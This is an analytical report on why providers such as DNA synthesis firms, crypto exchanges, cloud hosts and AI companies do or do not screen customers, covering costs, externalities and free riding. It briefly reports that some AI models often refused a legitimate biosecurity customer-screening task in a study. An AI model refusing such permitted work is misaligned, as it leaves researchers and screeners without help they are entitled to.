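# Why Providers Do or Do Not Screen for Dangerous Uses: Cost, Free Riding and Liability in DNA Synthesis, Crypto Exchanges, Cloud Hosting and AI

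## What is screening by providers, and who pays and who benefits?

Screening is the checking that a provider does to keep its product or service away from the few customers who would use it to cause serious harm. Providers that screen include companies that make DNA to order, cryptocurrency exchanges, hosting and cloud companies, and AI developers. Some providers screen because the law requires it, some screen without any such requirement, and some do not screen. A provider that screens pays for the checks itself, but most of the people the checks protect never buy anything from it.

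### One order for synthetic DNA

A scientist who needs a particular piece of DNA usually buys it from a DNA synthesis company. The scientist sends the sequence, a string of chemical letters, and the company makes the molecule and ships it. The *Companion Guide to Assist in Implementing the Recommendations of the Screening Framework* (2023), which the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) wrote for these companies and their customers, works through several such orders. In one, the head of a laboratory at a well-known American university orders DNA fragments, each at least 200 letters long, that encode parts of Ebola virus's envelope protein.

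The company's software first does request screening, which means checking what the customer is asking for, whether that is a DNA sequence or a prompt to an AI model. With DNA, the software searches for a sequence of concern, a stretch of DNA or RNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. Under HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023), the software takes each window of 200 letters in the order (HHS asked companies to cut this to 50 by October 2026) and finds the closest known sequence, the "best match". If the best match belongs to an organism or toxin on a US control list, the order contains a sequence of concern, unless the same sequence also occurs in an unlisted organism. Without this exception, the software would stop many innocent orders, because dangerous microbes share a good deal of DNA with harmless ones.

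The company also does customer screening, or know-your-customer (KYC), which means checking who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use. HHS recommends an identity check for every order and encourages companies to compare the name with the US government's lists of people and firms under export restrictions. HHS reserves the heavier demand, proof of a legitimate use, for orders that contain a sequence of concern and for purchases of machines that synthesise DNA.

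The Ebola fragments match a listed virus, so this becomes a flagged order, which an automatic check sets aside for human review. A staff member asks the laboratory head for evidence of a real research programme. This could include a grant number, a publication record or the university's approval of the experiments. Proof of registration with the federal programme that regulates the most dangerous pathogens would also help, though most work with genetic sequences from those pathogens needs no registration. The order stays pending until the company has received and reviewed enough evidence. Customers who know their order will raise questions can avoid the wait by sending the paperwork with it.

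The company then most likely ships the DNA. But HHS lists red flags that call for further questions, such as when the university has no record of the customer, or when the customer wants the package mislabelled, offers to pay more than the going price, or gives a home address and is evasive about it. If the answers do not settle the matter, HHS advises the company to refuse the order and contact the weapons of mass destruction coordinator at the nearest FBI field office.

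Real companies follow roughly this sequence. The consensus workflow in *Screening State of Play* (Kane and Parker, 2024), based on interviews with 18 DNA providers and related organisations, has the same steps, although some companies check the customer before accepting an order. The last step was the weakest, as companies seldom reported anyone to law enforcement and some did not know how to. HHS's guidance is voluntary, but a White House policy of November 2026 will impose similar steps on companies that supply federally funded life scientists. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the policy will supersede the relevant parts of the guidance once it is fully in force.

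Screening also produces false positives, which are legitimate customers or requests that the check wrongly flags or refuses. The flag on the Ebola order was correct because the question was fair, but a refusal would have been a false positive because the customer had a good answer. HHS's companion guide also has a clearer case. An amateur biologist orders hundreds of very short strands of DNA for an experiment in data storage. No strand is of concern alone, but the company's software finds that some of them together would form part of a virus that infects plum trees, which the customer didn't know. The company offers to send everything except those strands. She replies with a research plan, several published articles and a newspaper clipping, and the company ships the full order, later than she wanted it and after some work on both sides.

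A company partly chooses how many false positives it produces, because experts do not agree on what is dangerous. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (Beal and Alexanian, 2025) describes an industry working group that tried to sort a test set of sequences. Its members agreed on whether 76.4% of them were benign or potentially dangerous, disagreed about 5.1%, and judged the rest too poorly studied to classify. A company that blocks the doubtful sequences will lose legitimate customers who think it is overcautious, while one that ships them risks a penalty if a regulator later decides they are dangerous.

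### The same steps elsewhere

A cryptocurrency exchange, where people trade ordinary money for bitcoin and other digital coins, typically starts by asking the customer for an identity document and comparing the name with sanctions lists. Software then checks deposits and withdrawals for links to addresses that investigators associate with theft, ransomware or sanctioned groups. A compliance analyst reviews each alert and lets the transfer through, freezes the account or files a report with the authorities.

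A cloud company rents out computers and often knows little about what its customers run on them, so much of its checking happens after the sale. For example, a bank that finds a copy of its login page on a rented server sends a complaint to the cloud company's abuse desk, which handles reports of misuse by customers. Staff compare the complaint with the account's records, then close the case, warn the customer or shut down the server.

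An AI company, like a DNA company, can inspect the request itself. Classifiers, which are models trained to recognise dangerous content, score prompts and answers, block some and flag others for review. The company may then close the account or, in rare cases, alert the police. Some AI companies also verify the identity and employer of customers who want capabilities unavailable to the general public.

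### The provider's decision

Suppose that no law requires any of this. A company that looks only to its own profit will screen when

> cost of checks + lost sales < fraud avoided + reputation kept + expected liability avoided + business that depends on screening

The cost of screening is mostly staff time. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, points out that several tools for checking DNA sequences are free. But someone still has to read the flagged orders and write to the customers.

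Lost sales are the profit a company gives up when it refuses orders, or when customers who dislike the questions or the delay go elsewhere. This loss depends on whether competitors screen too. An impatient customer gains nothing by leaving if every other company asks the same questions, but if none of them does, any customer whose order is flagged has a reason to leave.

The most ordinary benefit of screening is that it helps prevent fraud. A customer who gives a false name may also be using a stolen credit card, and an identity check can catch both. Screening would have this benefit even if nobody ever misused the product.

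Reputation kept is the business that a scandal would destroy, multiplied by the amount by which screening lowers the chance of a scandal. Expected liability avoided is the amount by which screening lowers the chance of harm, multiplied by the chance that a court or regulator traces the harm to the provider and holds it responsible, multiplied by the sum the provider would actually pay. If any of these three factors is close to zero, so is the product, which is why poor traceability and limited assets greatly reduce expected liability avoided.

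The last term covers buyers, banks and other partners who will deal only with a company that screens. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, describes a German DNA provider that adopted a premium screening tool because its customers needed a supplier that screens in order to qualify for US research grants. For a cryptocurrency exchange, the partner is often a bank, and without one the exchange's customers cannot easily pay in dollars or euros. If no partner requires screening, the term is zero. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, notes that under the November 2026 policy, suppliers with only private customers still have little reason to bear the cost of screening.

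Most providers can make this comparison separately for each additional check. A company may therefore find it worthwhile to run every order through free software but not to pay someone to phone a university about doubtful orders.

### Society's version

For society as a whole, screening is worth doing when

> cost of checks + legitimate work delayed or lost < fall in the chance of harm × the whole harm

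"The whole harm" means everyone's losses, including those of people who have never heard of the provider. RAND Europe's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) makes this kind of comparison. The benefit is the expected reduction in damage to health and the economy from both accidents and deliberate misuse. The costs are compliance and what RAND Europe calls research loss, which is the value of legitimate research that screening delays, alters, prevents or drives out of the EU.

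Several of the provider's terms shrink or disappear in this version. When a customer switches DNA companies, the first company loses a sale, but society loses nothing if the research goes ahead and the second company is as careful as the first. The table compares the two versions.

| Effect of screening | What the provider counts | What society counts |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time and software | All of it | All of it |
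| A legitimate customer gives up | The profit on the sale | The value of the work that does not happen |
| A legitimate customer goes to a rival | The profit on the sale | Little, if the rival screens equally well |
| A catastrophe becomes less likely | Its own expected liability and loss of reputation | The entire expected harm |
| A large buyer insists on screening | The profit on that buyer's orders | Little, since the buyer would have bought from someone |

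An invented example shows how much less a company can gain from screening than the world does. Screening would cost a small DNA company $100,000 a year, made up of $70,000 for checks and $30,000 in lost profit on sales. The company would gain $10,000 from less fraud, $20,000 in reputation and $30,000 from buyers who insist on screening. Screening would also lower the chance that the company's DNA contributes to a $100 billion epidemic by 1 in 200,000 a year, which is an expected benefit to the world of $500,000 a year. If the epidemic came, there would be a 1 in 10 chance that anyone traced it to the company and won in court, and the company could pay at most $50 million. Screening would therefore reduce its expected liability by $50 million × 1/10 × 1/200,000, or $25 a year. The company's gains total $60,025, which is less than the $100,000 cost, so it does not screen.

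Society's benefit from screening is $100 billion × 1/200,000, or $500,000 a year. Even if delays to research cost $50,000 on top of the $70,000 for checks, screening is worth about four times what it costs. If one more university, whose orders bring in $50,000 of profit, announces that it will buy only from companies that screen, the company's gains from screening rise to $110,025 and it starts screening, even though the danger has not changed.

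Economists call the missing $499,975 an externality, meaning a cost or benefit of a company's action that falls on people outside the transaction. IFP describes the benefits of DNA screening as essentially a positive externality and concludes that providers who face a real cost and almost no perceived private benefit will not act unless they have to. RAND Europe likewise argues that providers bear the costs while society as a whole gets the security. Providers need not be foolish or callous for this to happen. They tend to think the risk is small, and IFP grants that the record so far supports them, since there is no known case of anyone building a bioweapon with synthetic DNA. But even if a provider estimated the risk perfectly, the gap between its own benefit and society's would remain, because most of the loss would fall on others.

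Competition makes the problem worse because companies can free ride, which means enjoying the safety or good name that others' screening produces without paying to screen themselves. A DNA company that skips the checks is as safe from an epidemic as its careful competitor, and it shares in the public's trust in the industry. It can also be cheaper and faster, and Beal and Alexanian warn that screening companies risk losing customers who prefer quick delivery and minimal review. So each company has a reason to leave screening to the others, even if all of them would prefer that everyone screened. Some companies that already screen want governments to make it compulsory, because a rule that binds their competitors would reduce their lost sales.

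The benefit to society also depends on whether rivals screen. If a dangerous customer turned away by one company buys the same thing from another, the first company has paid for a check that protected hardly anyone. The figure of 1 in 200,000 in the example applies only if this does not happen.

An externality can also push a provider towards too much screening. A company that refuses an honest researcher loses the profit on one order, while the researcher may lose a month's work or a whole project, and the company has no reason to count the researcher's loss. If a bank or a court punishes every bad customer who gets through, and nobody punishes wrongful refusals, the cheapest policy is to turn away anyone unusual, including the amateur biologist with her plum virus. More screening therefore benefits society only while the harm it prevents outweighs the legitimate work it blocks.

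Whether a real provider's gains exceed its costs is an empirical matter. Each of the following questions examines a term of the inequality or something that changes one, starting with the cost of checks in the industry where that cost is easiest to see.

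## What does it cost to screen orders for synthetic DNA?

Screening an order for a gene costs a DNA company about £1 on average, but about £74 if the software flags it. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) takes these figures from a British cost model for orders longer than 200 letters. On average, checking the sequence costs £0.10 and checking the customer's legitimacy costs £0.95. For a flagged order, these checks cost £0.53 and £73. The two sets of figures are consistent if companies flag a little over 1 per cent of orders, so most of the money goes on staff investigating a small number of customers.

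### Checking the sequence

The sequence check is cheap because a computer does nearly all of it. SecureDNA, one of the free tools, cuts an order into short pieces, scrambles them so that nobody outside the company can read the customer's design, and compares them with a database of hazards. According to *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024), the paper describing the design, the prototype could screen 10 billion letters a year on computers that cost about $8,000 a year to run. That is less than a tenth of a cent for a gene of 1,000 letters. A very large provider would also need about $6,000 of desktop processors at its end, or a server rented for $4,000 a year.

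IFP concludes that no provider in 2026 can credibly call sequence screening too expensive. This is hard to dispute for the automated part, but someone still has to interpret the matches. *Options for Synthetic DNA Order Screening, Revisited* (DiEuliis, Carter and Gronvall, 2017) reported that ambiguous orders accounted for most of the cost of sequence screening. Companies compared orders with the entire genomes of dangerous microbes, which include "housekeeping" genes that keep any cell alive and genes whose function nobody knows. A match to one of these genes may be harmless, but a highly trained person has to make that judgment.

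The US government heard the same complaint when it revised its guidance. *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security* (Sharkey, Lekveishvili and colleagues, 2024) reports that many commenters named manual review of false positives as the greatest cost of screening, because experts do it. But most commenters did not call the overall burden excessive. A better list of sequences would reduce manual review even without better software. An industry consortium has now categorised more than 1.1 million sequences for this purpose, according to IFP, though the list will need regular updates.

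### Checking the customer

Companies check customers in stages. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* describes a workflow in which the company verifies identity and basic legitimacy when a customer opens an account, then checks the shipping address and payment method at each order. The company asks about the user and the intended use only if an order is flagged. Recent British, international and industry standards divide the work the same way HHS's guidance does, according to *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*.

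The legitimacy check is slow because the evidence is spread across many sources. A reviewer has to find out whether the customer still works at the stated institution, whether the institution does life science, whether the email address belongs to it, whether the customer or the institution is on a sanctions list, and whether the customer has published anything that would explain the order. If there is little public information, the reviewer writes to the customer and waits for a reply.

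Acelas and colleagues tested whether AI models could screen customers. They built 41 customer profiles from real researchers and paired each with an invented order for a protein of concern. Two of the study's coauthors screened the profiles by hand, each taking about half. Five AI models screened the same profiles twice, once with only web search and once with web search plus direct access to publication databases and the US sanctions list. The table compares the manual screening with the best of these ten set-ups, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the extra databases.

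| Result per customer | By hand | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 15.6 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| Cost | $14.04 | $1.18 |
| Correct decisions on whether to raise a concern | 89.0% | 90.2% |
| Share of all tests passed | 79.7% | 89.8% |

The last row also covers whether the screener cited independent sources, whether those sources supported the claims, and whether the screener found relevant earlier work. So the AI's advantage was in documenting its answers. The two were level on the decision to raise a concern, which matters most for security, though with 41 profiles the test could not reliably detect a difference smaller than roughly 10 to 14 percentage points.

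Almost all of the cost is staff time, which Acelas and colleagues priced at $54 an hour using advertised customer service salaries at a large DNA company. The assisted check costs $0.10 for the model and its web searches and $1.08 for a person to read the report and decide on the order. Better or cheaper models can therefore save at most another ten cents unless companies let them make the decision, which Acelas and colleagues advise against. The comparison excludes the cost of setting up the system and training staff, as well as any correspondence with the customer after the reviewer decides to ship, refuse or ask for more information. Leaving out correspondence probably explains much of the gap between $14 and the £73 in the British model.

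A company might not save as much in practice. The human screeners were experts in screening tools but did not screen orders for a living, and they worked from an earlier, less refined version of the instructions given to the models. Every customer in the test had a publication, a patent or some other public trace, but real customers include students, technicians and start-ups with none. One author works at Aclid, which sells screening software. The researchers also had to leave out several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet, because these models often refused the task on biosecurity grounds.

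The more serious doubt is whether AI screening catches customers who lie. In a small additional test, a fictitious customer claimed to work for "PathoSense Labs" and used a web address that differed from a real Belgian company's only in its ending. Eight of the ten AI set-ups found accurate information about the real company and used it to clear the false one. A person who spends about a minute on the AI's report could easily miss the mistake. The study is good evidence that AI makes it cheaper to clear honest researchers, but it provides little evidence about the cost of catching a determined impostor.

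### The check as a share of the price

A gene-length order typically costs $70 to $210, according to IFP. A manual check costs $14.04, or 7 to 20 per cent of that price, and an assisted check costs $1.18, or 0.6 to 1.7 per cent. Assisted checking would therefore reduce the cost from one that many companies would notice to one that few would.

These percentages apply only to orders that need the full check. If a company flags between 0.5 and 4 per cent of its orders, the range RAND Europe uses, manual checks add between 7 and 56 cents to the average order, which is less than 1 per cent of the price of even a $70 gene. If a company ran the full check on every order, the higher percentages would apply to all of them, which is one reason the standards reserve it for sequences of concern.

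Repeat customers cost even less to screen because the company checks their identity only once, when they open an account. A company can also approve a customer for particular sequences and renew the approval from time to time, as Acelas and colleagues recommend. If a vaccine laboratory orders variants of the same viral gene ten times, one manual check spread over the ten orders costs $1.40 per order, about as much as a new AI-assisted check each time. This saving disappears when the laboratory switches to a different pathogen. Approvals also go out of date when researchers change jobs, and some screeners in the study missed that a customer had moved to another institution.

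Providers don't currently share approvals, so a researcher who buys from three of them goes through three legitimacy checks, and each provider pays for its own. IFP proposes a shared credential that a researcher would earn once and show to every provider. AEI suggests that the US government securely share its list of institutions registered to work with the most dangerous pathogens, so that providers could exempt researchers who have already shown they are legitimate. Either proposal would mean paying for one check per researcher instead of one at each provider, but every provider would then accept a mistaken approval.

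### Delay, lost customers and unclear standards

Screening can delay orders, and customers pay partly for speed. According to the Engineering Biology Research Consortium's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025), customers in many parts of the world can receive short strands within 24 hours and gene-length DNA in about a week. If a reviewer's questions take two days to settle, the gene arrives in nine days instead of seven, which many laboratories can accept, but the short strands arrive in three days instead of one. Screening therefore does more commercial damage to companies that sell the quickest and cheapest products, even if the review costs the same.

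The company's loss from delay depends on whether the customer leaves, and nobody has published a good estimate of how often that happens. Losing a single gene order costs the company $70 to $210 in revenue and less in profit. Losing all of a laboratory's business costs far more, so a company has reason to worry especially about regular customers.

Customers cannot easily predict these delays. In June 2025 NIST, the US government's standards institute, ordered three plasmids (small rings of DNA) for tests that detect mpox, smallpox and related viruses. The provider flagged the smallpox sequence and required follow-up checks on NIST, even though it is a federal laboratory. NIST then sent the same order to other providers and found that their ordering processes differed.

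Companies have a similar problem, because no authority has told them precisely how much screening is enough. AEI interviewed DNA providers and scientists who buy from them, and nearly all said that this uncertainty was the biggest cost of screening. Providers did not know how much to spend or whether they were spending more than their competitors. Scientists did not know which sequences would cause trouble or which documents would resolve it, and spent staff time finding out.

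This seems to conflict with the comments to the US government, which put expert review first. But the two answers may describe the same expense, since a company without a clear standard has to pay an expert to decide each doubtful case. AEI's interviews deserve some caution because its report argues for a legal mandate and lists a clear standard among the main benefits. The report also doesn't estimate the cost of uncertainty, so nobody can say how much a clear standard would save.

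### What a legal duty would add

RAND Europe's cost estimates are much higher, mostly because the main ones are for companies legally required to screen. It assumes that a legitimacy check costs €100 per flagged order, though it notes that some companies report $20. It expects companies to flag 0.5 to 4 per cent of orders and to release 95 to 99 per cent of those after review. Averaged over all orders, the checks would cost €0.50 to €4 per order.

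Under a screening mandate, companies would refuse many more orders than they do now, though still only a small share. RAND Europe puts current refusals at less than 0.001 per cent of orders and expects wrongful refusals to reach 0.01 to 0.11 per cent, at least a tenfold rise. Refusals would rise because a company that ships a doubtful order breaks no screening law when screening is voluntary, but could be penalised under a mandate. It would still face no penalty for wrongly refusing an order.

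RAND Europe based this forecast on the judgement of people responsible for compliance and legal risk at companies that screen. They know how companies make such decisions, but they were predicting behaviour under a law that did not yet exist, and their jobs may incline them to expect caution. The direction of the change is more certain than its size. RAND Europe estimates that each lost order would cost the EU about €1,000, several times the price of a typical gene, because researchers would abandon the work, move it abroad or pursue it in a more expensive way. The estimate ranges from €100 to €3,100.

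RAND Europe expects mandatory screening to cost private companies and researchers about 20 per cent of the value of the synthetic DNA market. The checks account for only part of this total, which also includes the time customers spend on paperwork and ordering procedures. RAND Europe estimates costs in 2027 at €57 million for customers and €160 million for providers. It counts indirect as well as direct costs for providers, on the grounds that complying with a legal duty also requires lawyers, record-keeping and management time.

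RAND Europe estimates these indirect costs at roughly one to three times the direct costs, based on a Canadian study of how regulation affects productivity. If a company flags 4 per cent of its orders and the average order is worth €100, the checks cost €4 per order and the indirect costs add another €4 to €12. Half or more of the company's screening bill can therefore depend on a multiplier that RAND Europe did not measure at DNA companies. Its estimate of providers' costs in 2027 ranges from €20 million to €470 million, so the actual cost is very uncertain.

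Even a 20 per cent rise in the price of synthetic DNA would matter little to customers. DNA usually takes up less than 1 per cent of a research budget, so the rise would add at most 0.2 per cent to the cost of research. But a provider can pass on the cost of screening only if its competitors' prices rise too.

RAND Europe states that Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder that campaigns for mandatory screening, commissioned its study and helped to pay for it with a donation. RAND says that its donors have no influence over its findings. Sentinel Bio's staff also wrote IFP's essay, so the two sources are not fully independent. A campaign for screening would benefit from low cost estimates, but RAND Europe's are high enough that it calls them "highly conservative". The funding is therefore more of a reason to examine the study's estimates of the benefits than its estimates of the costs, and its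 comparison of voluntary and mandatory policies depends on those benefit estimates.

### Falling DNA prices

Building the poliovirus genome from scratch cost $300,000 when researchers first did it in 2002. IFP says the equivalent DNA now costs less than $1,000. The wages of the people who review orders have not fallen alongside the price of DNA. DiEuliis and colleagues warned in 2017 that screening costs were staying roughly constant while synthesis became cheaper, so screening took a growing share of the total cost and companies that screened risked becoming uncompetitive. Comments to the US government made the same point, and NTI argues that the trend increases the economic pressure on companies to cut back voluntary checks.

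Suppose the price of a gene falls from $400 to $100 while a manual check still costs $14. For a flagged order, the check rises from 3.5 to 14 per cent of the price. If the company makes $10 of profit on the $100 gene before paying for the check, it loses $4 on every flagged order it checks by hand. It would do better to refuse the order without checking it or, if no law prevents it, to ship it unchecked. Cheaper DNA can therefore make a company more careless about dangerous orders or more unfair to honest customers, depending on which mistake it fears more.

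AI assistance has the opposite effect because it lowers the cost of each check. In Acelas and colleagues' study, the assisted check cost about a twelfth as much as the manual one, so DNA prices could fall almost twelvefold before the assisted check took up as large a share of the price as the manual check does today. This saving happens only once, though, because nearly all of the remaining cost is about a minute of human attention. To cut costs further, companies would have to flag fewer orders, reuse more approvals or let the software make more decisions.

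### Is screening too expensive for small companies?

AEI argues that small companies in the market for bulk DNA struggle mainly because large factories make DNA more cheaply, and that screening has little to do with it. Small companies that do well tend to sell long or difficult sequences, which are expensive to make, so screening is a small part of the cost. They also work closely with customers on each design, so they learn a good deal about them anyway. This is plausible, but AEI supports it with a description of the market and gives no company's accounts. IFP, by contrast, says that in the recent past manual customer checks took enough labour to deter smaller providers from screening at all.

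A hypothetical company that sells 5,000 orders a year at an average of $140 has revenue of $700,000. If it flags 4 per cent of orders, it has 200 to review. At $14.04 each, the reviews cost $2,808, or 0.4 per cent of revenue. With AI help, they cost $236. Even at RAND Europe's figure of €100 each, they cost about 3 per cent of revenue, which is unlikely to put the company out of business.

A salary might be hard for a small company to afford. If the company needs a half-time scientist at $50,000 a year to judge ambiguous sequences, write procedures and answer a regulator, that salary alone takes 7 per cent of its revenue. The same salary would take 0.14 per cent of the revenue of a company fifty times larger, although the larger company would probably need more than one such scientist. RAND Europe expects smaller firms to bear a proportionally heavier burden if the rules are badly designed,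 and AEI accepts that larger companies can spread their fixed costs over more orders.

The claim is therefore wrong about software and weak about individual checks, but it is partly right about small companies that must keep an expert on staff. Such a company can avoid part of that expense by hiring one of the vendors AEI describes, which sell "compliance in a box" and handle both sequence and customer checks. This helps only if the vendor charges by the order, since a large annual fee would bring back the fixed cost. AEI also proposes that regulators accept lighter paperwork from start-ups that already know their customers well.

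## Why do some DNA companies screen voluntarily while others do not?

Screening most orders is cheap, but that alone gives a company no reason to do it. Several DNA companies nonetheless began screening in the early 2000s, years before the US government published any guidance. Jonathan Tucker's *Double-Edged DNA* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2010) describes one of them, Blue Heron Biotechnology of Washington state. Blue Heron at first checked only its customers. After the 11 September attacks and the anthrax letters of 2001, it also began comparing orders with the genomes of dangerous microbes.

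By 2010 the software had flagged many orders, but none came from anyone with bad intentions. Nearly all were for vaccine development or basic research. In July 2009, for example, a Japanese government laboratory ordered 30 per cent of the genome of Lujo virus, a haemorrhagic fever virus that scientists had discovered less than a year earlier. Blue Heron reviewed the order and filled it.

### How the industry formed a consortium

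In June 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* invented a company name and ordered a 78-letter piece of the smallpox genome for delivery to a house in London. The full genome has 185,000 letters, and the reporter had taken scientific advice to keep the piece harmless. But the story revealed that many companies checked orders only sometimes or not at all. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, think companies probably took the story as a warning that one misused order could damage the whole industry. That summer Blue Heron and six other companies formed a consortium to harmonise their checks.

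The founders also hoped to influence the law and get clearer rules in place before anything went wrong. In 2004 Congress had made it a crime to synthesise smallpox virus without authorisation, punishable by 25 years to life in prison. The law defined the virus so broadly that it arguably covered the related virus used as a vaccine, so a company could have abetted a felony by filling an innocent order. The founders worked out a way to report suspicious orders to the FBI, but the consortium depended on volunteers and gradually became inactive.

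Five German companies formed a second group in 2007, the International Association Synthetic Biology (IASB), and drafted a code of conduct. Under the code, software would compare every order with GenBank, a database of all publicly available DNA sequences, and a human expert would judge the closest match. In mid-2009 the two largest makers of synthetic genes, GeneArt in Germany and DNA2.0 in California, proposed a faster, cheaper method. Their software would compare orders with a list of dangerous sequences, which they would update often, and no expert would have to interpret the results.

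By September the two companies had abandoned the proposal. According to Tucker, it met considerable resistance because it would have caught less than the methods already in use, and Epstein and colleagues give the same reason. The proposal seems to have failed because many companies already paid experts to review matches, which made it easy to see that the cheaper standard was weaker.

Neither account identifies the critics, so it's hard to tell whether competitors, customers or security specialists mattered most. Tucker quotes Stephen Maurer, a policy scholar at Berkeley, as saying that if companies follow a standard because they cannot compete without it, there is nothing voluntary about it. At least one large customer did apply such pressure: the drug company AstraZeneca already required its DNA suppliers to follow screening guidelines. But one customer is weak evidence of why a whole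 industry adopted screening, and Maurer had taken a side in the contest. Bionity's *IASB Finalizes Code of Conduct for Gene Synthesis* reports that he helped to write the German code.

GeneArt and DNA2.0 kept meeting other large suppliers in secret. On 19 November 2009 they joined Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies in announcing the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), which had its own screening protocol. The protocol included the expert review that GeneArt and DNA2.0 had wanted to drop, and Tucker found it remarkably similar to the German code. By then the companies disagreed mainly about who would decide the technical details. The German association had left these to a future expert group, and Blue Heron and GeneArt objected that this group would not answer directly to the companies. The IGSC's founders kept those decisions for themselves, which worried smaller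 companies.

Eight days later the US government published draft guidance that was weaker than either industry standard. Under its "best match" method, companies did not have to look for dangerous microbes missing from the official lists, such as the SARS virus at the time. At a scientific workshop in January 2010, one participant warned that companies which favoured cheap screening would adopt the government's method and that their competitors would have to follow. HHS kept the method in its final guidance, but the industry did not lower its written standards to match. Epstein and colleagues note that the IGSC's 2017 protocol covered more pathogens than the guidance and had people interpret ambiguous matches.

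### What members promise and who checks

IGSC members promise to compare every gene order with the consortium's database of regulated pathogens and with at least one large public database. An expert reviews any match. Members also check customers' names against government lists, keep their records for eight years, and sell genes from regulated pathogens only to established laboratories doing legitimate research. The original protocol required members to refuse any order that encoded an infectious virus or working toxin on the main US control list.

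The consortium checks little of this after a company joins. A new member must run a set of test sequences through its screening system, but Kane and Parker found that the IGSC requires no further tests. Members can warn one another about suspicious customers through an internal reporting system, but they don't have to use it, and only one member mentioned it unprompted in the interviews.

Many members don't test their own screening either. Seven of the providers in Kane and Parker's survey evaluated their screening at random or regular intervals. Several of the others argued that they didn't need to, because their systems were automated or because people reviewed every flagged order. Reviewing flagged orders reveals false positives but not dangerous orders that the software failed to flag, so a company that skips the tests could miss such orders for years without knowing.

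Membership brings practical benefits as well as duties. Members get the pathogen database, which would be expensive for a small company to build, and hear from other members how rules are changing. These benefits may explain why all four new companies in the survey joined before they finished designing their own screening procedures.

### What companies told interviewers

Kane and Parker contacted 56 DNA providers and related organisations in autumn 2023. Thirteen never replied, 15 declined, another four declined but supplied some information, and six began arranging an interview and then stopped answering. Of the 18 that took part, 14 were IGSC members, one was the IGSC itself, and three were non-members.

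The members agreed on the basic procedure but differed on the details. The IGSC required them to screen sequences of 200 letters or more. Only six reported using that limit, while the rest screened everything or set a lower limit, between 20 and 60 letters. Lower limits catch smaller fragments but produce more false positives, so these companies accepted extra work that no rule required. Three members thought screening was not too costly. The other established members noticed the cost, though many called it reasonable compared with the consequences of making something dangerous.

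All three non-members thought the IGSC's protocol did not apply to their kind of business. Two of them, one making short single strands and the other copying existing DNA, followed no screening rules because they believed none covered them. None of the three had a formal procedure for reporting suspicious orders, but several members lacked one too.

This comparison is a poor test of the effect of membership. Eight of the members made genes from scratch and none of the non-members did, so any difference between the groups could come from their products. The survey includes no company that makes genes to order and has chosen not to join, which is the kind that matters most here. Such companies also had the least reason to agree to an interview. Kane and Parker suspect that they interviewed the most responsible part of the industry and that practice elsewhere is less rigorous, "perhaps much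 less".

### Reasons to screen

Fear of a scandal gives large companies a much stronger reason to screen than it gives small ones. Suppose a bioterrorist attack using ordered DNA would cost the industry $100 million in profits, and screening by every company would remove a 1 in 100 chance of such an attack each year. Screening is then worth $1 million a year to the industry. A company with 30 per cent of orders removes 30 per cent of the risk by screening and would bear 30 per cent of the loss, so it gains $90,000 a year. A company with 1 per cent of orders gains $100 a year. The large company has to check 30 times as many orders but gains 900 times as much.

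The example assumes that dangerous customers are spread evenly and do not try elsewhere after a refusal. It also leaves out the extra damage to a company that investigators identify as the source, which could ruin a small firm. Even so, it suggests why five of the largest suppliers founded the IGSC.

Large customers can also push companies to screen. Tucker argued in 2010 that companies gained nothing by skipping the checks. Screening was too cheap for skipping it to give a real price advantage, the black market was too small to sustain a company, and the industry was consolidating into a few suppliers that would all need the big drug companies and research institutions as customers. The argument holds for a company that sells to AstraZeneca but is weaker for one whose customers are small laboratories that never ask about screening. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) reports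 that some American companies and many foreign ones still skip screening to reduce costs.

Export law is a more definite reason to screen, because it binds companies even where screening is voluntary. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) warns that a company that does not screen may unknowingly ship a prohibited sequence abroad. Many of the flags that Kane and Parker heard about concerned import and export licences and had little to do with danger. A company that has built a system to catch these sequences can also use it on domestic orders for little extra money, and ten of the providers in the survey used one standard procedure for both domestic and foreign orders. A company that sells only within its own country has less need to build such a system.

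Personal conviction is harder to measure. Blue Heron screened orders before the industry had a standard, and some IGSC members chose stricter limits than required, which suggests that their leaders believed in the work. But companies that agree to an interview about security are likely to be the ones that care about it, and some of those with stricter limits may have been preparing for new guidance. Conviction can also fade or be lost when staff change, and the first consortium became inactive even though it had willing volunteers.

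Companies were explicit from the start that they hoped to shape regulation. Epstein and colleagues write that the industry acted at least partly to ensure that any government requirements would be well reasoned. The effort seems to have worked, since HHS's guidance resembled what IGSC members already did. In January 2010, the IGSC described the government's draft as largely consistent with its own protocol. A small company outside the consortium benefits from the same regulations without having worked for them, so this motive too is strongest for large companies. Companies also have less reason to screen in advance once they believe that no rules are coming, although some now ask for legislation themselves.

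### Reasons not to screen

A company that screens pays for it every week and may never see the benefit. Many of the providers in the survey said they had never received an order worth reporting to the authorities, and those that had reported any had done so only once or twice. This could mean that dangerous customers are rare, that they avoid companies that screen, or that the checks miss them. A manager who sees only one company's orders cannot tell which explanation is right, and the first is the most comfortable to believe.

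When HHS issued its guidance in 2010, some experts argued that synthetic DNA had not increased the danger much, because building a working virus takes skills that people learn by working in a laboratory and cannot get from a published sequence. Even if a company rejected this argument, most of the benefit of its screening would go to people who were not its customers.

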